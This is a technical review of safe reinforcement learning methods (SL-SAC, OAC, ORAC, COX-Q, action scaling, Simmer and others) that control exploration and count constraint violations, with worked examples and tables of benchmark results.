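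*Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (SL-SAC; Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) makes the safety penalty stricter by updating λ with the average cost of the worst half of recent episodes instead of all of them. In the earlier example of nine episodes with no cost and a tenth with a cost of 250, the average exactly meets the limit of 25, so the ordinary rule leaves λ unchanged. The worst five episodes average 50, so SL-SAC raises λ.

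The agent estimates reward with three pairs of critics and adds random noise to their training updates (a technique known as Langevin dynamics). The noise keeps the critics from becoming too similar or settling on a poor solution. Adding noise to the cost critic's updates made training unstable, so the agent trains that critic without it.

The main experiments used ten tasks from Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. Each method had five runs, and the finished policies acted without random noise:

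| Task | Return, SAC-Lagrangian | Return, SL-SAC | Cost, SAC-Lagrangian | Cost, SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,707 | 3,104 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,777 | 2,828 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,582 | 3,004 | 28.2 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 14.1 | 13.1 | 26.9 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,142 | 5,184 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 935 | 1,293 | 18.6 | 12.5 |
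| Car, driving in a circle | 19.6 | 17.7 | 29.3 | 8.9 |
| Car, reaching a goal | 11.9 | 22.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| Point robot, moving in a circle | 71.6 | 46.7 | 29.0 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 15.0 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 16.9 |

SL-SAC had a lower safety cost than SAC-Lagrangian on every task and a higher return on six. Of the six methods compared, it had the lowest cost on seven tasks, including one tie. When Keswani and colleagues measured cost by its ordinary average instead of focusing on bad episodes, the cost was often near or above the limit, so that focus seems to help. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, SL-SAC had a lower cost than the other methods, but every method stayed above the limit.

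The same comparison offers a rough check on whether automatic temperatures make agents less safe. It included constrained versions of SAC and of TD3, which has no temperature, each with the same two rules for λ. Across the ten tasks, the SAC versions exceeded the limit in 7 of 20 cases, and so did the TD3 versions. The conflict therefore doesn't seem to make trained SAC policies noticeably less safe on these tasks, though the algorithms also differ in other ways. These costs were measured after training, without exploration. The conflict should matter more during training, when the agent's random actions count towards its cost.

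### Why a higher temperature can keep an agent away from danger

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Viability of Future Actions* that an agent that values entropy has a reason to avoid hazards. This contrasts with the earlier suggestion that a safe agent should act less randomly.

Suppose a fence stops the agent from stepping off the cliff. On an open tile it can choose among four actions, for an entropy of up to 1.39. Beside the fence it has only three, for an entropy of up to 1.10. Over ten tiles beside the fence, it loses up to 2.9 units of entropy. Avoiding that loss could justify a detour that lowers reward by two points at τ = 1, but not at τ = 0.1. The agent therefore keeps further from the edge as τ rises, because open tiles give it more safe actions to choose from.

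Like the SARSA agent beside the cliff, it plans for its own randomness and takes a route where an unexpected action does less harm.

A penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't block them. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes. Above a certain penalty, the agent's most likely action is safe in every state from which it can still avoid failure. But the required penalty grows with the temperature τ, so any fixed penalty becomes too small at a high enough temperature. If an unsafe action is worth 20 points less than a safe one, it is about two billionths as likely at τ = 1, but 14% as likely at τ = 10.

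Agents trained at several fixed temperatures, without outside disturbances. For testing, their own randomness was switched off and noise was added to their actions. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards an angle that its motor was too weak to hold, and falling past horizontal counted as failure. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood more noise. Higher temperatures also made a hopping robot more robust, but it moved more slowly, and training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

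Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against gradually lowering the temperature if robustness matters. This advice is compatible with the case for a lower entropy target because the two recommendations concern different stages. In a simulator, a designer can train at a high temperature, accept the accidents, and then use only the most likely actions. A robot that learns in the real world has to take the random actions as well.

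The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, no randomness in how the environment responds, and an agent that has already found the best policy for its temperature and penalty. They show that a higher τ makes the best constrained policy keep more options open. In the experiments, this also protects against noise, but the paper leaves proving that to future work.

The argument also depends on entropy never being negative, which is true for discrete actions. An agent that ends the episode by falling there loses all its future entropy bonuses. With continuous actions and SAC's usual negative target, the bonus is typically negative and slightly reduces the reward at every step, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode early. Unless the rewards or the penalty offset this, the entropy term could make falling slightly more attractive.

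None of this protects an agent early in learning. Until it learns that stepping off the cliff is dangerous, all four actions appear good at the edge, as they do anywhere else. The entropy bonus rewards it for trying all four, and at a high temperature it steps off on about a quarter of its visits. The multiplier can't prevent this, because λ rises only after the agent has incurred costs. SL-SAC even holds λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous.

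## How can measured violations control the size of exploratory steps?

The temperature sets how widely a soft actor-critic agent spreads its actions, but not in which direction it explores. In each state, the policy is a normal distribution, so the agent tries actions on either side of the mean equally often. Several methods move the mean before the agent draws an action. This exploratory step has a direction and a length, and a cost limit can affect both.

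### Moving the mean towards promising actions

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea for tasks without a cost limit. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overrating actions. But a good action may look bad only because one critic underestimates it. The policy then narrows around a worse action, and the agent doesn't collect the data that would correct the mistake.

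Symmetrical exploration is also wasteful. A policy that has moved gradually to the right has already sampled the actions on its left, so about half of its random draws yield little new information.

Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) still learns from the lower estimate, but explores with a higher one:

Q_high = average of the two critics + k × half the difference between them

Suppose both critics value the current mean action at 5.0, but one values a slightly larger action at 4.8 and the other values it at 5.4. The lower estimate falls to 4.8, so SAC's policy would move away from the larger action. With k = 1, the optimistic estimate rises to 5.4, so OAC tries larger actions, and the results show which critic is right.

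A trust region limits how far the mean can move. Its size, κ, is the largest allowed KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the action is a single number, the mean moves by √(2κ) standard deviations. With κ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it moves by 0.2.

The formula uses only the direction of the slope, so neither the size of the expected gain nor the units of reward affect the length of the step. The trust region keeps the agent close to actions for which its estimates are reasonably accurate, and Ciosek and colleagues note that it makes catastrophic actions less likely. But the relative size of the step is the same whether or not the agent is near a hazard.

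On a simulated humanoid, OAC reached an average return of 5,033, compared with 4,586 for SAC. On four other robots, the results ranged from a modest gain to no clear difference.

### Adding a cost limit

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend OAC to tasks with a safety cost. They start from Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), which applies the cost limit to the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, instead of the average of all outcomes. Their method, ORAC, moves the mean in the direction that most increases

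Q_high(s,a) − w × Qc_low(s,a)

Qc_low is an optimistic estimate of the worst-case cost. It is the average of several cost critics minus a multiple of their standard deviation, so an action whose cost is uncertain gets the benefit of the doubt. The weight w depends on the Lagrange multiplier λ and the cost limit d:

w = max(0, λ + Qc_low − d)

With λ = 3 and d = 10, an estimated cost of 8 gives a weight of 1, and an estimated cost of 12 gives a weight of 5. If λ is 1 instead, an estimated cost of 8 gives a weight of zero, and the agent explores for reward alone. The formula adds a cost to λ, which is measured in reward per unit of cost, so the balance depends on the units the designer uses for cost.

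The step length doesn't depend on cost. It follows a fixed schedule, falling linearly from 4 to zero by the end of training. For a one-dimensional action, the printed formula makes the initial step a shift of four standard deviations, so only about 2% of the agent's draws would fall within two standard deviations of the policy's own mean.

### A cautious agent in a maze

McCarthy and colleagues use a maze with two routes to the goal to show why a safe agent might need optimism. The short route passes a place where a guard is sometimes present, and has a cost of 20 when the guard is there and 2 otherwise. The long route always has a cost of 4, and the cost limit is 5.

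If the guard is present 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7, which is within the limit. But its worst 5% of outcomes all have a cost of 20, so an agent that applies the limit to those outcomes should take the long route.

They trained ten agents with each method for 500,000 steps and counted how many learned to take the long route:

| Method | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
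|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ORAC | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

SAC-Lagrangian always took the short route, as expected for a method that accounts only for average cost. The WCSAC agents that failed got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the error.

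With the more frequent guard, ORAC also needed fewer steps on average than WCSAC, 230,000 against 308,000. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. The six successful WCSAC runs must have averaged about 180,000, so ORAC's advantage came from failing less often, not from learning faster. McCarthy and colleagues also helped both methods by placing a small bonus in one corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long route.

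### ORAC on larger tasks

The benefit was smaller in Safety Gymnasium, where a simple robot had to reach a goal or press the correct button while avoiding obstacles. The limit was 10, and it applied to the average cost of either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes. The cost columns give that average for the finished policies:

| Task and constraint | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Cost, WCSAC | Cost, ORAC |
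|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Goal, worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Button, worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Button, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

McCarthy and colleagues call the reward of 11.2 significantly higher than 10.1, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was more than 3 for both methods. The clearest gain is on the button task with the worst-half constraint, where only ORAC met the limit.

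Even that result depended on tuning the amount of optimism. Four other settings were tested, with four runs each. None met the limit, and two had a higher cost than WCSAC.

In CityLearn, a simulated building, the agent had to keep the temperature comfortable and limit electricity demand despite random power cuts. ORAC's reward was about 8% better than WCSAC's (−1,299 against −1,418). Cost in the worst 5% of episodes averaged about 700 for both methods, within the limit of 720. ORAC also had about 7% fewer temperature violations during power cuts.

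All these costs come from finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration during training, and they suggest that future methods should switch between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is meeting its limit.

### Removing the conflict between reward and cost

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies the cost limit to exploration itself. Its method, COX-Q, chooses the direction of each exploratory step and then its length.

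If the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent ignores cost and moves the mean towards higher reward. (The pseudo-code, unlike the text, also subtracts λ times the cost slope in this case.) If the estimated cost is above the limit, the agent takes the reward slope minus λ times the cost slope, then finds the closest direction that neither raises the estimated cost nor lowers the estimated reward.

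Suppose a car can change its acceleration and its steering. Reward rises by 4 per unit of acceleration and by 1 per unit of steering. Cost rises by 2 per unit of acceleration and doesn't depend on steering. If the policy is equally random in both, the rule gives these directions, with acceleration first and steering second:

| λ | Starting direction | Problem | Adjusted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
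| 1 | (2, 1) | raises cost | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | lowers reward | (−0.35, 1.41) |

With λ = 1, the starting direction would make the car accelerate even though it is already over the speed limit. The adjustment removes the acceleration and keeps the steering.

With λ = 3, the adjustment makes exploration less cautious. Without it, the car would brake firmly, but because braking lowers reward, the adjusted car brakes only a little and steers more. If the car controlled only its acceleration, no direction would satisfy both conditions and the mean wouldn't move. The policy can still learn to brake, because the adjustment applies only to exploration, but a strict safety rule would require braking even at the loss of reward.

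### Shortening the step

COX-Q then calculates how far the agent can go before it uses up its allowance. Let r = d − Qc be the remaining allowance at the policy's mean action, and s the rise in estimated cost per unit of step. If s is above zero and some allowance remains,

step = min(full step, r/s)

The full step is the longest one that the trust region permits. With a limit of 10, a slope of 10 and a full step of 0.5, the rule gives:

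| Estimated cost before the step | Remaining allowance | Step | Estimated cost after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 11 | −1 | 0 | 11 |

In the second row, the full step would have raised the estimated cost to 13. The calculation resembles the one for the cap on ε, which also divides the remaining allowance by the extra cost of exploring. If cost falls in the chosen direction, the agent takes the full step even when the cost is above the limit.

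Above the limit, the agent therefore takes either the full step or none. This matters after the agent has removed a conflict. In the car example, the direction (0, 1) leaves the optimistic cost estimate unchanged, but the step rule uses the critics' average estimate. If that average falls even slightly in this direction, the agent takes the full step, and if it rises slightly, the agent doesn't move the mean.

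The rule also assumes that cost changes linearly with the action. Near a sharp boundary, the slope at the current action may be close to zero even though a slightly larger action would be disastrous. Like the cap on ε, the rule can let the total cost exceed the limit, because the critic doesn't count the agent's later exploratory steps.

A designer must also convert the limit to a discounted value, because the critic discounts future costs. For a limit of 10 over a 400-step episode, with γ = 0.975, the formula that Li and colleagues use gives about 1. Comparing the critic's estimate with 10 would make almost every state look safe.

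### Resizing the trust region from measured cost

Everything so far depends on estimates, but COX-Q also has a slower rule that adjusts κ according to the cost the agent has recently incurred. This can correct for a critic that is consistently too optimistic. It also keeps the agent from jumping back and forth near a good policy, where the slopes are close to zero and change sign at random but the step doesn't shrink with them.

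The sensible rule is to shrink the trust region when recent cost is above the limit and enlarge it when cost is below. The printed formula does the opposite. It chooses κ, between zero and a maximum, to minimise

κ × (d − recent average cost)

If the limit is 10 and the recent cost is 6, the expression equals 4κ, which is smallest when κ is close to zero. If the recent cost is 14, it equals −4κ, which is smallest when κ is at its maximum. An agent that followed this formula would explore least when it was safe and most when it was unsafe.

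The pseudo-code doesn't resolve the question, because it refers back to the formula. But Li and colleagues switched the rule off in their driving experiment because cost was always above the limit and exploration would have shrunk to zero. That makes sense only if high cost reduces κ, so the formula almost certainly has the wrong sign. The paper's rule for λ has the same form, which is correct there because λ should rise with cost.

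The rule's pseudo-code averages the cost of recent individual steps, so the limit must also be per step. For example, a limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes 0.025 per step.

Like λ, κ responds only after the agent has incurred a cost, so it can't prevent the first violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent doesn't control its training cost effectively while its cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. They suggest adding other safety methods or a learned model of the environment.

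### Training and test costs

COX-Q also changes how the agent estimates reward and cost. Each critic predicts a range of possible totals instead of a single average. The agent pools these predictions and can drop some of the highest reward predictions and lowest cost predictions, which counteracts its tendency to overestimate reward and underestimate cost.

Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on four simulated robots that had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit, with ten runs per method. Every step above the speed limit had a cost of 1. The main text gives a cost limit of 5 per episode, but the appendix gives 25. COX-Q earned high returns with less data than the other methods. Its training cost stayed near or below the limit, particularly in the middle and later parts of training, while the other methods that reuse old data had higher training costs on at least one robot.

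The finished COX-Q policies incurred almost no safety cost, so exploration accounted for most of the cost allowed during training. This is what a separate limit on exploratory steps should achieve.

The second set of tests used five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. COX-Q's returns were similar to those of the best alternatives on two tasks and clearly higher on the other three. Training and test costs ended below the limit but exceeded it early on, when the critics underestimated cost.

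To find out which parts of the method mattered, Li and colleagues also trained agents with the new critics and either ORAC's exploration or no optimistic exploration. All these agents earned higher returns than the older methods, so most of the gain came from the critics. With the speed limits, both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the safety cost during training, but only COX-Q kept it under control.

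How the agent explored made little difference in the navigation tasks. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q and ORAC usually chose similar exploratory steps. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimating cost was the main obstacle in these tasks.

A later paper, *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It uses the correlation between errors in the reward and cost estimates to remain cautious about cost without being too pessimistic about reward. Without any optimistic exploration, COP-Q earned about as much reward as ORAC on three difficult navigation tasks. The paper doesn't compare it with COX-Q.

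### Learning to drive

The hardest test for COX-Q was a driving simulator with three situations: overtaking on a two-lane highway, turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, and doing the same at a T-junction. Colliding, leaving the road, or driving on the wrong side each had a cost of 10. The cost limit was 0.01 per episode, or one such event in 1,000 episodes.

The table compares COX-Q with ORAC and with CAL, a version of SAC that uses deliberately high cost estimates and no optimistic exploration. In this test, ORAC used the same type of critics as COX-Q. Training accidents include collisions and leaving the road, and the test consisted of 2,000 episodes in each situation:

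| Situation | Training accidents, CAL | Training accidents, ORAC | Training accidents, COX-Q | Test collisions, CAL | Test collisions, ORAC | Test collisions, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

COX-Q had 57% fewer training accidents than ORAC, so its rules for direction and step length seem to make optimistic exploration much safer. ORAC also ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking tests, a strange failure that COX-Q never had.

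However, CAL had the fewest training accidents, about 14% fewer than COX-Q. COX-Q's finished policies collided less often than CAL's, but that may be due to its critics rather than its optimistic exploration, because the driving test didn't include an agent with those critics and no optimistic exploration. Li and colleagues also trained only one agent per method in each situation.

None of the methods came close to meeting the limit. Even at the intersection, COX-Q crashed or left the road in 14 of 2,000 tests, for an average cost of 0.07, seven times the limit. In overtaking, its cost was about 50 times the limit. Li and colleagues attribute the many collisions there partly to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

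### Scaling down the whole action

In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) reduce the action itself instead of the exploratory shift. An ordinary SAC or TD3 agent learns to maximise reward and proposes an action. Two cost critics estimate the action's future cost, and a separate network, the regulator, uses the higher estimate to choose a factor ρ between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. If the agent proposes forces of 0.8 and 0.5 on two of a robot's joints and the factors are 0.25 and 1, the robot applies 0.2 and 0.5.

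The regulator learns to minimise

w₁ × Qc(s, ρa) − w₂ × ln ρ

The first term favours smaller actions if they have lower estimated costs. The second becomes very large as ρ approaches zero, which stops the regulator from scaling the robot's actions down to nothing. If the estimated cost is proportional to the action and equals q for the full action, the best ρ is w₂/(w₁q), capped at 1.

In tests with an ant-like robot, the best values were w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.0015. With these values, an estimated cost of 0.0003 halves the action, and one of 0.01 reduces it to 1.5% of its original size. This fits the method's aim of zero cost, whereas COX-Q lets the agent explore until it has used up its cost allowance.

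Dawood and colleagues tested the method in three runs on each of five simulated robots with speed limits. On the walking robot, a standard constrained method accumulated 126 times as much cost during training as the TD3 version of the regulator. Other gaps were much smaller. On the half-cheetah, for example, the closest competitor accumulated only 15% more than the TD3 version.

The paper reports that its method had the lowest cumulative cost on every task, but in its own results for the walking robot, a method called Safety Editor had about half the cost of the SAC version. The largest differences may also partly reflect different aims, because many constrained methods try to keep cost within a positive limit rather than eliminate it.

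On the humanoid, the regulator worked with a separate factor for each joint, but a version with one factor for the whole action failed to learn. The regulator also partly tolerated faulty sensors and motors. In one test, the strongest random noise roughly doubled the cumulative cost after a million steps, from 412 to 849, and lowered the return from 2,571 to 1,510.

Speed limits suit this method well, because weaker movements usually make a robot slower. In other tasks, a smaller action may be more dangerous. A car approaching a wall needs to brake hard. If the agent proposes accelerating, the regulator can weaken the acceleration but can't turn it into braking. COX-Q can move the mean towards braking, provided its cost estimates are accurate and braking doesn't lower the estimated reward. Dawood and colleagues leave to future work both costs that don't depend on the size of the action and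 automatic tuning of the two weights.

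## How should violations be counted, and how can the safety limit be scheduled?

The Lagrange multiplier and COX-Q's trust region both respond to the agent's average cost, so they can't respond to anything the average leaves out. Suppose two agents each spend ten steps of a 50-step episode in a hazard zone, at a cost of 1 per step. The first touches the edge of the zone ten separate times, and the second stays inside for ten steps in a row. Both have a total cost of 10 and a cost rate (cost per step) of 0.2. If the zone is a hot surface, the second agent will probably suffer far more damage, but an algorithm that uses either number treats the two alike.

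### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

To separate such cases, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It works as follows:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. From each batch of episodes that the agent collects, keep the highest result.
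3. Divide training into thirds. Within each third, average the worst 10% of the batch results.

In the example above, the first agent's episode scores 1/50 = 0.02 and the second's scores 10/50 = 0.2.

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on Circle2D, a small task in which the reward rises as the agent approaches the centre of a circle. A hazard zone covers the centre, and the best safe position lies in a corridor on the far side. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, the zone also has gaps in which an agent can get stuck. The table gives averages over three runs on that level:

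| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost of finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.0 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 6.3 |
| SAC with a barrier penalty | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but late in training the unsafe runs in WCSAC's worst episodes were about two and a half times as long as CPO's. The true gap may be larger, because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode.

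The table also shows why EMCC can't replace a cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, a policy-gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier, has the lowest late scores because it learned to cross the hazard zone by the shortest path. The crossing takes about nine steps, or 0.18 of an episode, and breaks the cost limit every time. WCSAC's final policy, by contrast, has almost no cost. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

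Dividing by episode length helps compare episodes of different lengths, but it can score a short run of unsafe steps as worse than a much longer one. In a hopping task where a fall ends the episode, TRPO-Lagrangian at first had a lower cost per episode than SAC with a barrier penalty, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC, which adjusts for length, was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. However, eight unsafe steps in a ten-step episode score 0.8, while 400 in a row in a 1,000-step episode score only 0.4.

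### When a safe episode cancels an unsafe one

Averages also hide violations when they combine episodes. Suppose an agent changes its policy after every episode, and four successive policies have expected costs of 4, 16, 4 and 16. With a limit of 10, the excesses are −6, 6, −6 and 6, so the average excess is zero. A strict count adds only the positive ones:

strict violation = Σ max(0, J_c(πₜ) − d) = 0 + 6 + 0 + 6 = 12

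Most proofs about Lagrangian methods bound only a total in which safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. An algorithm could satisfy such a bound and still be unsafe in every second episode, even though the safe episodes don't undo the damage from the unsafe ones.

The cancellation can happen in practice, not just in the proofs. In the standard method, the policy and the multiplier can oscillate around the solution without converging, so that safe and unsafe policies alternate. The guarantee then applies to a mixture that picks one of the past policies at random, while the last policy may be unsafe.

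In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had already proved a strict bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but their algorithm needs a lot of computation. The 2024 method needs less. It adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on large values of λ, which together damp the circling. Its strict violation over T episodes grows no faster than T^0.93, ignoring logarithms. This guarantee is weak, because halving the average violation per episode could take about 20,000 times as many episodes.

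Another remedy is to update the multiplier using the strict count. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) does this by accumulating only positive estimated violations. In the example, the ordinary rule would alternately add and subtract 6, while the modified rule would add 12 in total, so a safe episode can't cancel the increase from an unsafe one.

Even the strict count can miss one disastrous episode in ten, because it uses each policy's expected cost. It also doesn't depend on the order of episodes, so it is 12 whether the two unsafe episodes are consecutive or separated.

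### Telling the agent what remains of its allowance

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, change both what the agent observes and the limit it trains under. Their method, Simmer, adds the remaining allowance z to the state. It starts at the limit and shrinks with every cost:

z ← (z − c)/γ

Without discounting (γ = 1), z is the limit minus the cost so far. Suppose the limit is 10 and the quickest route to the goal adds a cost of 5. A robot that has used 2 of its allowance can take that route, but one that has used 8 can't. Without z, the policy receives the same input in both situations, and Satija and colleagues' backward value is also the same in both.

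Simmer builds on *Saute RL* (2022), which replaces the reward with a fixed penalty whenever z is below zero. In a task where a simulated car had to reach goals, *Saute RL* reports an average cost of 0.22 during training, compared with 13.7 for a well-tuned Lagrangian method. At least 99% of episodes had no cost. The remaining episodes must therefore have had an average cost of at least 22, so there were a few serious failures despite the low overall average.

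### Which way should the limit move?

Simmer starts with a limit below the final one and raises it in stages. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that agents with lower limits had smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suspect that a strict limit quickly teaches the agent to avoid the most dangerous actions.

*Safety Modulation* does the opposite, lowering the limit in a straight line from ηd, where η is greater than 1, to d. With d = 25, η = 2 and a schedule of 100 epochs (rounds of training), the limit is 50 at first, 37.5 after 50 epochs and 25 from epoch 100. The limit starts high because an untrained cost critic may penalise harmless actions, and an agent under a strict limit may settle in a small safe region before it has explored enough.

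Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also begin with a loose limit when the agent is unsafe, but they start from its measured cost. If that cost is 100 and initially steady, their target after t units of training time is

25 + 75(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed. With k = 0.1, the target is about 80 at time 10, 40 at time 30 and 28 at time 50. Because the target changes gradually, the multiplier doesn't jump in response to a huge initial excess.

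A falling limit makes sense in a simulator, where early violations do no harm. If early violations would cause harm, a rising limit is better, although an untrained agent may break it too.

### A controller for the limit

The simplest version of Simmer raises the limit on fixed dates. This has the same weakness as a fixed schedule for ε, since the limit rises even if the agent is still unsafe. A second version therefore uses a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard tool in engineering that responds to both the current error and the sum of recent errors. The designer still supplies a reference schedule. After each epoch, the controller does the following:

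1. It measures the agent's cost and subtracts it from the reference limit. A negative error means that the agent was unsafe.
2. It smooths the error, using new smoothed error = (1 − q) × old smoothed error + q × latest error.
3. It multiplies the smoothed error by a gain K_p, and the sum of recent smoothed errors by a second gain K_i. Adding the two gives the proposed change.
4. It adds a correction if the previous change was too large to apply in full.
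5. It cuts the proposed change to a maximum size and adds the result to the training limit.

The correction in step 4 guards against wind-up. When the agent is very unsafe, the proposed change exceeds the maximum, but the sum of errors keeps growing. That sum can keep lowering the limit after the agent has become safe. The correction equals a third gain, K_aw, times the part of the previous change that the controller cut off.

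Suppose the reference and the training limit are both 20, K_p is 0.1, K_i is 0.05, K_aw is 0.5 and the largest allowed change is 1. With no smoothing (q = 1), three epochs might go like this:

| Measured cost | Error | Proposed change without correction | Proposed change with correction | New limit with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −3 | −3 | 19 |
| 40 | −20 | −4 | −3 | 18 |
| 15 | 5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 17.75 |

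The agent is safe in the third epoch, but without the correction the limit would still fall by the full 1. The printed formula corrects only the next change and does not alter the stored sum. Old errors stay in that sum until they leave the window over which the controller adds them up.

Sootla and colleagues set q to 0.995, so step 2 gives almost all the weight to the latest error and hardly smooths it. When they tried values of 0.005 or less, the controller didn't respond to occasional violations and the agent kept committing them. Large values made the limit swing more early on. Without the wind-up correction, the controller always made its maximum change and couldn't respond to violations.

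A third version uses Q-learning to learn when to move the limit. Its states are the possible limits, and its actions are to lower, keep or raise the current one. If the agent is clearly unsafe, lowering the limit earns 2 points and anything else loses 1. If it is clearly safe, raising the limit earns 2, keeping it earns 1 and lowering it loses 1. In borderline cases, keeping and raising both earn 1. The learner follows an ε-greedy rule with ε set to 5%, so it occasionally raises the limit at random.

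### Tests of Simmer

One task was to swing a pendulum up from one side while keeping every episode within the limit. Both adaptive versions reduced the number of unsafe episodes. The PI controller did better than Q-learning, but it relied more on the designer, who had chosen when the reference limit should rise. An initial burst of violations remained, and Sootla and colleagues don't think their approach can avoid it without further assumptions about the environment.

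When the constraint applied only to average cost, adding z to the state removed almost all violations in the pendulum task, so changing the limit was unnecessary.

The larger tests used six Safety Gym tasks and the fixed schedule, which raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The comparison was with a Lagrangian method that had a limit of 25 throughout:

| Task | Cost per 100 steps, fixed limit | Cost per 100 steps, Simmer | Final return, fixed limit | Final return, Simmer |
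|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 2.51 | 1.77 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| Point robot, button | 2.56 | 1.83 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Point robot, push | 2.28 | 1.77 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Car, goal | 2.55 | 1.78 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| Car, button | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Car, push | 2.01 | 1.44 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

Simmer reduced the safety cost incurred during training by 22% to 30%, and most final returns were similar. The lower limits alone can explain nearly all of this reduction. Episodes in Safety Gym last 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 per episode allows a safety cost of 2.5 per 100 steps. Four equally long stages with limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 would allow an average of 1.75 per 100 steps, close to what the agents incurred in most tasks.

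That is still useful because the finished policy can use the full allowance of 25 after a safer training run. But the results don't show that Simmer explores more efficiently within a given allowance. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

### Safety margins that shrink

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that also starts with a tight limit and loosens it, and proves a bound on the strict count of violations. In episode t, the agent trains against a limit of d − mₜ, where the margin mₜ shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6). (The paper constrains a quantity that must stay above a threshold, so it adds the margin instead.) Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the margin takes 64 times as many episodes.

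For all but an initial period, the proof bounds the violation in each episode by

max(0, learning error + bias − mₜ)

FlexDOME prevents oscillation with an entropy bonus and a penalty on λ, which together cause the bias. If the margin is large enough and shrinks no faster than the learning error and the bias, it eventually covers both, and later episodes add nothing to the strict total. For example, if the error and bias together were 3/t^(1/3) and the margin were 1/t^(1/6), the margin would cover them from episode 729 onwards. In the real proof, part of the learning error shrinks about as slowly as the margin, so the margin has to be multiplied by a very large constant.

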